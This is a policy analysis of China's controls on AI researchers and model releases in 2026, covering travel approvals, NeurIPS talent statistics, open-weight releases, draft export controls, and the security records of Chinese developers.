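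But regulators do not seem to have learned everything important from these contacts. If Anthropic's account of the relayed prompts is right, Alibaba and DeepSeek were sending users' questions to Claude during the CAC's campaign, yet the CAC cited both companies as good examples in July.

Supervision also adds risk if it gives more people access to secrets. Suppose that 50 employees can copy a model and that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. Adding 20 officials with the same individual risk raises it to about 6.8%. In this invented example, the officials would have to reduce each person's risk by more than a quarter just to offset the risk from their own access.

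There is no public evidence that Party secretaries or state-appointed directors can copy model weights, and many probably see only plans and budgets. Other policies could spread technical secrets more widely. According to Johnson, a 2025 government plan requires companies in major state projects to contribute intellectual property to national pools. More organizations would have access to a training method in such a pool, and a foreign spy could look for the one with the weakest security.

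Officials also told leading technology companies to build new data centers for training and running models in places where the authorities can see more of what happens in them, and warned that licenses for other sites would take longer, according to two people cited by The Information in *China Tightens Control Over AI Data Centers*. Trained inspectors could use that visibility to find badly protected servers, and officials could use it to direct scarce chips to favored projects. The article does not establish which purpose officials had in mind.

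## Do the travel controls keep researchers and their knowledge in China?

A growing share of leading AI researchers work in China, but the travel controls cannot explain much of that growth because most of it came before the state applied them widely. No public data show how many people the controls have kept in the country since then. They may stop some senior engineers from joining foreign companies, but they may also push younger researchers to leave sooner and may discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning.

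### Where do leading AI researchers work?

The best figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They studied people with papers at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's most selective meetings. The conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors (40%) from their first degree to their current workplace.

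| Share of researchers traced | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 57% | 69% |

The career histories come from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own details. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), AI tools processed the data and people checked the results. Researchers who keep a complete profile may differ from the 60% of authors missing from the sample.

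The 2022 figures come from a much smaller random sample, so some of the change could reflect the method. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives slightly different 2022 shares from the same project, 42% for US institutions and 28% for Chinese ones. A difference of a few points would not cancel a 14-point rise in China's share. The Economist's separate analysis also found that the supply of Chinese researchers grew rapidly. The share of NeurIPS authors who started out in China rose from 29% in 2019 to 51% in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

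NeurIPS authors are not the same group as the people the travel controls target, which is a bigger problem for judging the controls. Peking University and Tsinghua University ranked first and second as workplaces in 2025, so the sample includes many academics. An engineer who trains unreleased models at Alibaba may publish nothing and so never appear in the sample.

### Why did most Chinese researchers in the United States stay there?

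Sheehan and Zhuang tracked researchers who had already moved from China to the United States. Of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, 100 had a first degree from China and were doing research at US institutions. Six years later, 87 of them were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

The 87% figure is close to the historical rate. Through 2018, nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed an AI doctorate in the United States stayed for at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* Because it covers only 100 people, the 87% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, but it still rules out a mass return by this group.

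China can overtake the United States in the number of Chinese-trained researchers even if few return from abroad, as long as most new graduates stay in China. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 Chinese-trained researchers work in the United States and 60 work in China. Over six years, ten of the 100 return to China, and 300 new researchers graduate there, of whom 240 stay and 60 move to the United States. The United States now has 150 and China has 310. The American share has fallen from 63% to 33%, although nine out of ten of the original group stayed in the United States.

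More Chinese AI researchers seem to be staying in China. In 2019, 37% of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree were at Chinese institutions and 56% were at American ones. By 2025, 69% worked in China. Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the United States has kept the researchers it already had but is probably attracting a smaller share of new ones.

### What does "30 to 1" count?

In 2025, there were 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every researcher in China who had moved the other way, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Ma's study puts the ratio at 46 to 1 in 2022. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) uses the phrase "made the reverse move", which could be read as counting only people who moved that year.

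The ratio compares the number of researchers with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States, whenever they arrived, with the number of researchers with an American first degree who work in China.

The ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who return home. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, took his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then returned to China. Under these definitions he is a Chinese-origin researcher working in China, so he is on neither side of the ratio. The ratio shows that China attracts few people who began their studies in the United States, but it doesn't show how many Chinese researchers are returning.

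Ma's study also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures closely match the difference between the number of people in the sample who work in each country and the number who took their first degree there, so they reflect moves over whole careers rather than in a single year.

### Did the controls cause the shift toward China?

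The timing suggests that the travel controls did not cause most of the rise in the share of Chinese-trained researchers working in China. That share rose by about 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, before any reported travel controls on private AI staff, and by another 12 points by 2025. The wider approval requirement became public in May 2026, after the last of these counts.

DeepSeek's restrictions began earlier, in 2025, but they covered too few people to explain the national figures. About 5,860 people in Ma's sample had a Chinese first degree. Even if the sample included all 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, and all of them would otherwise have gone abroad, keeping them in China would account for less than four of the 12 points. The true effect must be far smaller, since DeepSeek had only about 130 employees at the time and many of them probably had no plan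 to emigrate.

Better jobs are a more likely cause. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance said, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too," in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. ByteDance, Ant, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou all had recruiting booths at NeurIPS 2025. Ma said pay at Chinese AI companies was now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley salaries, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

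Recruiters told the Financial Times that pay in China can even be higher after taxes and living costs, as summarized in AI Directory's *China draws AI researchers back from Silicon Valley*. Some returnees also mentioned safety and their children's schooling. Before Bloomberg reported the wider travel controls, headhunters in Beijing were offering Silicon Valley pay to Chinese engineers at Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Financial Radars' *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article.

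American policy has also pushed researchers toward working in China. Since 2018 Chinese students have faced long visa delays and proposals to ban them, and a 2020 order restricted visas for some graduate students. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The Trump administration's proposed fee of $103,265 for a new H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, came too late to affect the 2025 figures but could discourage later applicants. According to ABC 17 News, the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie told CNN that Chinese universities regard recent American changes, including research cuts, as "a gift from Trump" for recruitment across the sciences.

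South Korea and the United States keep a larger share of their researchers than China does, without travel approvals like China's. In Ma's study, 77% of researchers with a South Korean first degree worked in South Korea, and 89% of those with an American first degree worked in the United States. Both countries differ from China in many ways, but a high retention rate does not require control over foreign trips.

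### What data would show the effect of the controls?

To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know who had to get approval, when the requirement began for each person, and who later took a job abroad. The simplest comparison would be between people who need approval and similar people who do not:

effect = (change in departures among those who need approval) − (change in departures among those who do not)

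Suppose departures fall from 6% to 2% a year among people who need approval to travel, and from 6% to 5% among similar colleagues who do not. Better pay or tighter US visas might explain the one-point fall that both groups share. The controls would probably explain the other three points of the first group's fall.

The two groups would rarely be so similar in practice, because officials reportedly choose people for their importance, and companies offer the same people the most money to stay. One solution would be to compare researchers who became subject to the rule early with equally senior researchers added later. Bloomberg's sources expect the authorities to add more people, so this comparison may become possible, but only if someone can obtain the lists.

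This test would miss people who left before officials could add them. Researchers could detect early emigration by comparing how many AI graduates from Tsinghua and other leading universities go abroad with how many graduates in less sensitive subjects do. Moves to Britain, Canada or Singapore would be especially useful to track because US visa policy affects them less. To test whether the controls deter people from returning, researchers could compare return rates for Chinese AI researchers abroad with those for Chinese scientists in other fields, before and after May 2026.

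Future NeurIPS data may not show whether the controls keep researchers in China. In March 2026 the conference announced that it would not review papers from institutions under US sanctions, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). If that keeps some Chinese authors away, China's share could fall without anyone changing jobs. The first counts after May 2026 will also mostly reflect old decisions, since many researchers in the 2025 sample chose where to study or work several years earlier.

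### Who might stay, leave early or never come back?

The controls most directly affect a senior engineer with a foreign job offer. If officials refuse permission to travel, the engineer cannot move to the foreign company's office, and the company may hire someone else. A slow approval could also lose the engineer the offer. If the trip is approved, the family requirement makes it harder to turn it into a permanent move.

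A younger engineer, say a 25-year-old in Hangzhou, might want to work in London at some point. Without the controls, she could spend five years at DeepSeek and then apply. With them, doing well at DeepSeek makes officials more likely to consider her important and restrict her travel, so the safest time to leave is before she has achieved much. Invezz's *Top Chinese AI talent face new overseas travel restrictions* (2026) predicts that some engineers may have to decide earlier in their careers whether to remain in China, but it gives no data on people who have done so.

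Researchers already abroad also have reason to hesitate about moving back. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, warns that returning to China can mean losing the freedom to leave. It cites two weapons scientists who returned after 1949 and were persecuted during the Cultural Revolution. A more ordinary worry today might be separation from a child at an American school or a parent-in-law in California. Some Chinese researchers in the United States also avoid foreign trips because they fear that US officials will not let them back in, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Moving to China could free them from that worry but subject them to Chinese limits on leaving.

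Whether China gains overall depends on how many people respond in each way and what they know. If over five years the controls kept 20 senior engineers from leaving, but caused 40 younger ones to emigrate early and deterred another 20 from returning, China would have 40 fewer researchers. It would still gain if each senior engineer were worth more than three times as much to the country as each of the 60 people it lost.

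The answer also depends on whether the controls are meant to protect secrets or improve research. A graduate who leaves at 24 takes almost none of a developer's know-how, so early emigration does little harm to current secrets, but it means China will have fewer experienced engineers ten years later. Likewise, someone who never returns from a job at Google takes nothing out of China, but China does not benefit from what they learned abroad.

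Barriers in both countries may most affect people whom neither government considers important. Li, a scholar at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects founders and elite researchers to keep finding ways across borders while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile, according to ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). Chinese travel approval makes the first part of this forecast less likely because it targets the elite directly, but the visa and career risks Li describes affect everyone.

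### Pay and shares, or permission to leave?

Ma told Lianhe Zaobao, in a remark quoted by Nusca, that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. Chinese companies are already offering large financial incentives. ByteDance has given its AI team special stock options to prevent departures, and a robotics start-up advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist, according to Semafor's *China’s AI talent war heats up*. Other AI and chip companies are handing out shares.

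Employees usually receive shares over several years and lose any they haven't yet received if they leave, so shares can keep people much as a travel rule can. But well-paid engineers stay by choice, and generous offers also attract researchers from abroad. Travel restrictions make the same jobs less attractive to both groups. According to Semafor, Bloomberg warned that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese companies to keep valued engineers.

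The case for coercion is that a national average barely reflects the few people whose departure would do the most damage. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart found that only 31 of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers had worked on all seven. If a foreign company hired five of those 31, China's retention rate in Ma's sample would fall by less than 0.1 points, but the company might acquire much of what DeepSeek knows about building its models.

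Foreign companies want Chinese AI researchers. Half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, according to a leaked list reported by 凤凰网. Some foreign employers can pay more than a Chinese start-up, and no salary will keep an engineer who wants to leave for political or family reasons.

But if a few people matter this much, China also loses more when researchers abroad are deterred from returning. Only ten of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's study went to China, but two of them founded companies, two took leading jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. Apple had wanted to hire one of the founders, Yang Zhilin, but he told his supervisor that he would always regret not trying to start his own company, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). If the travel controls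 deter one future founder of his caliber, China could lose more than it gains by keeping several senior engineers.

Ma's argument is stronger for the workforce as a whole. Retention rose for years without broad controls, and pay attracts people both in China and abroad. The argument for coercion is plausible for a small group like DeepSeek's 31 regular authors, who know a great deal and already work in China. It weakens as officials restrict more people, because more young engineers then have reason to expect the same restrictions.

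DeepSeek shows how much a company can achieve with researchers who have stayed in China. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 53.5% had worked only at Chinese institutions, including ten of the 31 regular authors. Among those who had also worked or studied abroad, 70.3% ended up in China. That figure is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, since people who write papers for a Chinese company are especially likely to live there.

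### Which knowledge needs a person to move?

Travel controls can keep an engineer in China, but some of what the engineer knows can still leave the country. Publishing a paper can make a new method available worldwide the same day, and DeepSeek has described much of its work in papers. Chinese researchers can also call or message former classmates and supervisors at American companies and universities.

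A large company can also move knowledge between its own offices. ByteDance has offices in San Jose and Seattle, so an engineer in Beijing may be able to explain a technique to colleagues there in a video meeting, which a travel rule would not prevent.

| Know-how | How it can cross the border | What travel approval can stop |
|---|---|---|
| A published method | Papers, released code and recorded talks | Nothing |
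| A short unpublished idea | A call, a message or a conversation with a visitor | Only conversations abroad |
| Detailed settings, data recipes and records of failed experiments | Files, long messages or remote work | Only copies and explanations that a traveler takes abroad |
| Skill at running and repairing a large training run | Months of work beside other engineers | Most of the transfer, as long as the expert stays in China |

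The skill in the last row is what Li calls the "tacit layer", the part that "stops moving" when people do. For example, if a training run on thousands of chips suddenly becomes unstable, an experienced engineer might recognize from a few graphs that the problem is in the data, not the hardware. She could explain one case in a message, but a new team would need to work through many with her nearby before its members could make the same judgment.

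Travel approval is therefore best at slowing the transfer of skills that people learn by working together. A delay can be valuable even if the engineer eventually leaves. If better methods keep halving the computing power needed to train a model every eight months, a two-year delay covers three halvings, and an engineer who learned no new methods in that time would need about eight times as much computing power as the latest methods require. But an engineer who keeps working at DeepSeek while waiting for permission keeps learning, and will have newer secrets to take abroad.

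## Are Chinese models harder to steal, and why are so many given away?

China restricts travel by AI researchers even though many of their employers let anyone download their best models. The two practices conflict less than they seem, because a company that releases a model's weights usually keeps its training data, many of its methods and its next model secret. No public evidence shows that Chinese companies guard those secrets better than American ones, and the known incidents involve weaknesses that travel restrictions would not fix.

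### What does an open release give away?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and put its weights on Hugging Face less than two weeks later, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot calls it a "3T-class" model, meaning it has roughly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot cannot recall the weights or stop anyone from removing the model's safeguards.

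The file contains the result of the training but no record of how Moonshot did it. Meinhardt and colleagues note that developers rarely share their training data or training code, even for models they call open.

| Material | Does an open release include it? | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and design of the finished model | Yes | Run the model and adapt it |
| Training data and code | Rarely | Try to repeat the training |
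| Training methods | Partly, in technical papers | Improve other models |
| Records of failed experiments | Almost never | Avoid the same mistakes |
| Models still in development | No | Get the next model early |

Travel controls therefore protect know-how that an open release does not give away and that K3.1 Pro's engineers could bring to a foreign company's later models.

The case for the controls is weaker when a company publishes its methods. DeepSeek describes much of its work in papers, and in October 2026 it released DeepInfer, the software it had used internally to run its models, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). An engineer who worked only on DeepInfer now knows far fewer secrets.

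### Why do companies publish their weights?

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a cycle in which free models attract users, wide adoption speeds up development, and better models attract more users. By March 2026, outside developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Luong also thinks releasing models openly has helped Chinese companies stay close to the leading American models despite having fewer advanced chips.

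A company that is short of chips probably has another reason to publish its model. A start-up like Moonshot could not easily run its model for users worldwide, but foreign users who download the weights provide their own servers. They can also keep their data away from a Chinese company's computers, which matters to a bank or a hospital.

Researchers at these companies gain standing among their foreign peers when they release a strong model, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Competition also makes it hard for a company to keep its models closed. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

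Alibaba releases the weights of some models and withholds others. Bloomberg reported that it launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it can charge customers each time they use a closed model. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed is poor evidence of new state pressure, because Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while publishing smaller Qwen models.

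The government has supported open models too, though Meinhardt and colleagues warn that this support may not last. At an AI conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping promoted open-source AI but also called for new laws and systems to monitor risks. The research firm Trivium China (2026) thought his speech suggested that controls on releasing new models and distributing their weights might tighten.

Some companies already hold back abilities they consider dangerous. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so the published model is still much better at hacking.

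### What did officials discuss in mid-2026?

In June and early July 2026, Chinese officials met leading companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and the National Development and Reform Commission, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also took part. This account comes from three unnamed people cited in a Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Neither the agencies nor the companies responded to Reuters.

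Two of the sources said the possible limits covered both closed and open models. Two said officials were still discussing the scope and might apply the limits only to future models. A later article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West's access* (2026), adds that MOFCOM asked the companies whether and how to stop foreigners from downloading weights, and how to restrict transfers of training data.

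The most severe idea was to treat the leak or theft of a company's AI technology as a national-security offence, but only one source told Reuters that officials had discussed it. The same source said officials had raised new restrictions on who could fund AI start-ups.

Such an offence might deter an engineer in Hangzhou from selling a model, although Chinese law already punishes the theft of trade secrets. It would do little against a hacker in another country. It could make security worse if staff who left a server open by mistake were afraid to report it.

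Two sources said Chinese officials worried that the US government might use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, against Chinese interests. Keeping Chinese models at home could stop foreigners from getting one with similar skills, but it would not protect Chinese computers from Mythos.

At a roundtable in May, a group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed that companies file a simple notice before releasing basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced technology. They would bar the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to use within China. This is the best-documented of the 2026 proposals because an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, but it was not government policy.

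Limiting foreign access to a model is difficult even when it runs on a company's own servers. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot turn off the copies people have downloaded.

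### What has China decided since the talks?

China has not adopted most of these ideas. Its main response so far is the draft export catalogue of October 2026, which would leave the open release of models largely unrestricted.

| Idea from May to July | Position after the October draft |
|---|---|
| Limit foreign access to advanced models | Use through websites, apps and APIs stays outside the controls; installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's server needs a license |
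| Limit foreign downloads of weights | Companies get an automatic license for future open releases |
| Ban the release of the most sensitive models | A proposed export ban covers a few narrow types of model and tool |
| Make leaks a national-security offence | Not in the draft |
| Restrict who can fund AI start-ups | Not in the draft |

The draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters but exempts models that companies have already published, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). A MOFCOM spokesperson told Xinhua that with an automatic license, a company could basically export as soon as it had reported the transfer. Chinese companies that run models in their own data centers abroad would get the same treatment.

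Under this rule, a company could give a 3-trillion-parameter model to the whole world with an automatic license, but it would need an ordinary license to install a closed model of the same size for one customer in Singapore. That makes sense if the government wants to encourage open models while controlling private deals, but less sense as a way to keep powerful weights from foreign rivals, who can download whatever a company publishes.

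Parameter count is also a rough measure of what a model can do. A well-trained model with 1.5 trillion parameters would fall below the threshold, yet it might be more capable than an older one with 2.5 trillion.

The proposed bans are narrower, covering the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, as well as AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code, and would restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. It is unclear how officials would treat a general model that is good at hacking, such as K3.1 Pro.

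DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have used the new system. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls the result state approval, while ifeng's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) says the companies completed registration. The difference matters because officials can normally refuse to approve a release, while registration may only require the right forms.

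The process took less than a week, which left little time to test the models. MiniMax's registration also covered some unreleased models. The October reports do not mention Moonshot, so it is unclear whether the company registered before publishing K3.1 Pro, which is well above the threshold.

Still, officials learn about a release in advance through registration. If they later decided a model was too dangerous to publish, they could end the automatic license and review each release.

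On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and the public could comment until 15 November. No final catalogue seems to have followed by early December. There also doesn't seem to be a new law that makes AI leaks a national-security offence, although Order 841, published about three weeks after Reuters' report, allows exit bans for some breaches of technology rules.

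### How long would it take to copy an unreleased model?

A thief with access to the right server could copy a large model in a few hours. The time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would move it in 8,000 seconds, or about two hours and 13 minutes.

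| Parameters, at one byte each | 10 gigabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 9 days |
| 2 trillion | 27 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes | 19 days |
| 3 trillion | 40 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 28 days |

Real transfers are often slower, but a thief could shrink the file first. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve every transfer time in the table, usually with some loss of quality.

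Holding engineers' passports does nothing to prevent this kind of theft, because nobody has to cross a border. It might stop an engineer from carrying a hard drive abroad, but the engineer could upload the file or give the drive to someone else.

A limit on outgoing traffic would help much more. A chatbot's answers are tiny compared with its weights, so the servers that run it need little outgoing capacity. If an answer is 4 kilobytes, a connection limited to 10 megabits per second could send about 27 million answers a day. Copying a trillion-parameter model over the same connection would take nine days even if the thief used all of its capacity, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from systems that hold its weights. Comparable statements from Chinese developers are hard to find.

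How much a theft matters also depends on whether and when the company plans to release the model's weights. Someone who stole K3.1 Pro's weights on the day Moonshot announced the model would have had them less than two weeks before they became public. Stolen Qwen4-Max weights would stay valuable for much longer because Alibaba does not release them.

An open-weight developer still needs good security, even if it publishes every finished model, because it may also have versions it never intends to publish. If Moonshot still has the version of K3.1 Pro that scored 90.5% on the hacking test, a thief who copied it would get the abilities that the company tried to keep out of the public model.

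A closed model can also leak from a customer. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. China's proposed license for models installed on foreign customers' servers would let officials consider this risk before a company hands over the model.

### How good is security inside Chinese developers?

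RAND's 2024 report offers a useful yardstick. Its five security levels describe which attackers a developer could probably keep away from its weights:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who make a limited effort against many targets
3. criminal groups and insiders
4. ordinary operations by the leading state hacking groups
5. the highest-priority operations of the most capable states

RAND's 2026 report extended the approach from model weights to know-how. No leading Chinese developer seems to have published an outside audit of its security against either version, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

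The best-known incident was in January 2025, when researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys for DeepSeek's software, and the researchers could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it within an hour of hearing from them, but Wiz's chief technology officer told Reuters that it had been so easy to find that others had probably found it too.

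An amateur could have read those logs, so the database would have failed even RAND's first level. Wiz did not report finding any model weights, and DeepSeek may have guarded its training servers far better. But Wiz found users' chats exposed only weeks before The Information reported that DeepSeek's staff could no longer travel freely, a restriction meant to protect what employees knew.

In 2024 ByteDance fired an intern who, the company said, had deliberately interfered with the training of a model. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). ByteDance said the sabotage had not affected its commercial models and that online reports had exaggerated the damage. Although the case involved tampering rather than theft, it suggests that a junior employee could reach systems that the company should have protected from him.

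Published promises are weak evidence of what companies do. Zhipu, now Z.ai, agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to international safety commitments that included protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework for managing severe AI risks in July 2025, but the framework does not bind private companies.

Outside ratings do not settle whether Chinese models are harder to steal either. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, none of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, scored above a D overall. The best American companies got a C+, while Meta and xAI were also in the D range. The index grades six areas, including risk assessment and governance, but not information security. A company can also get a low grade for publishing little about its work, even if its servers are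 secure.

This evidence is too limited to rank Chinese developers against American ones on security. It does suggest that DeepSeek, at least, was not well defended when the travel controls began. Its security may have improved a great deal since January 2025, but outsiders have no good way to check.

### Do systems under state control leak less?

Very large leaks at several of China's police and security contractors suggest that state control does not reliably produce secure computer systems, since these organizations should have some of the best if it did.

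In the summer of 2022, an anonymous seller offered records on about a billion people for 10 bitcoin, then worth roughly $200,000. The seller said the data came from the Shanghai police and amounted to more than 23 terabytes. Reporters called people listed in a sample and confirmed some details, but the authorities never publicly confirmed the leak. Security researchers found that a control panel for the database had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year.

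That file was about ten times the size of Kimi K3's weights. Copying it at 1 gigabit per second would have taken more than two days, and apparently nobody stopped the transfer.

In February 2024, someone posted hundreds of internal documents from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor that worked for China's police and intelligence services. They included employees' chats, price lists and details of foreign targets. In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of material leaked from organizations that help build China's internet censorship system, including a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Of the three leaks, this one is the most like an AI developer losing its secrets, because it included source code and work records.

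Other governments fail in similar ways. Hackers stole records on more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office in a breach discovered in 2015. Large leaks also attract more attention than police databases that stay secure. DeepSeek's engineers may well be better at protecting servers than a city police force.

The three cases show that a state with great power over its officials and contractors can still leave a database without a password or fail to notice someone copying its files, but they cannot show that state control makes leaks more likely. An agency that took charge of an AI developer's security would need skilled engineers and regular tests as much as legal authority.

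### Why have no thefts come to light?

No theft of weights from a Chinese developer has become public, but both thieves and victims have reasons to keep quiet. A company that discovers a theft may want to protect its reputation and avoid punishment, and some companies never notice that anyone has copied a file.

A smaller theft at OpenAI stayed hidden from the public for more than a year. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, and The New York Times reported the breach only in July 2024.

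Suppose each theft has a 10% chance of becoming public. If thieves had copied models from Chinese developers three times, the chance that none of the thefts became public would be 0.9³, or about 73%. A lack of public reports would therefore be only weak evidence that no thefts had occurred.

Foreign rivals may also have made little effort to steal Chinese models. Nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download, and a leading American developer would gain little from the weights of a model weaker than its own. Most known accusations of copying are against Chinese companies. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six of them of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Caixin Global. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, some of Kimi K3's abilities came from a model Anthropic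 already has.

American companies could still learn from unpublished Chinese methods, especially ways to train good models with fewer chips. Intelligence agencies might also want an unreleased model to learn what it can do, even if it trails the best American ones. Both would have more reason to steal if a Chinese company took the lead and kept its best model closed. The lack of known thefts from years when Chinese models were behind, and often free, is weak evidence of how well their developers would withstand much stronger attempts.

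## What do the controls cost research?

There is little direct evidence that the travel controls have slowed Chinese AI research. Chinese companies attended a major conference in large numbers six weeks after Bloomberg reported the wider approval requirement, and developers kept releasing strong models through 2026. The clearest damage to scientific contact that year came from a dispute over US sanctions, and a chip shortage probably holds developers back much more than missed trips do. But isolation can take years to affect research, so studies of earlier breaks in scientific contact are a useful guide to what may happen.

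### Conferences and visits

Very few missed trips are on record. The Wall Street Journal's February 2025 report on travel warnings mentioned two. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that month, and the head of another leading start-up cancelled a US trip in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. Liang rarely appears in public, so he may have declined for his own reasons.

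The warnings did not keep Chinese companies away from the United States. About nine months later, in December 2025, ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor of NeurIPS in San Diego. A researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the conference's top papers, according to Nikkei Asia.

The first big test after Bloomberg's May 2026 report was the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul from 6 to 11 July. Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi were platinum sponsors, and Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Meituan also sponsored the conference, according to *ICML 2026现场直击*, an on-site report by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. Several companies sent technical leaders as well as recruiters. ByteDance arranged for more than ten authors from its teams around the world to present their work at a recruiting event.

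Luo Fuli, who heads Xiaomi's MiMo model team and used to work at DeepSeek, gave a talk in Seoul and appeared at Xiaomi's booth the next day. She seems to be the kind of person an approval list would cover. Either she was not on it or officials let her travel.

Alibaba's teams had more than 170 papers at ICML and Tencent's had more than 50. *ICML 精选 Spotlight Poster 汇总* (陈, 2026) reports that the conference accepted 6,352 papers, so the two companies contributed to roughly 2.7% and 0.8% of them. These figures don't measure attendance, because a university co-author can present a paper while the company's main author stays in Hangzhou. Nobody seems to have published a count of company authors who attended a 2026 conference in person.

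DeepSeek and Moonshot do not appear among the ICML sponsors that 雷峰网 listed. Small companies often skip sponsorship, and without earlier lists for comparison, the absence of these two is weak evidence about travel approval.

Trouble getting foreign visas may keep more researchers at home than Chinese exit controls do. Chinese authors submitted the most papers to IJCAI, a large AI conference held in August 2026, but visa problems kept many of them from attending, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. Daily flights between China and the United States were also still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level in late 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

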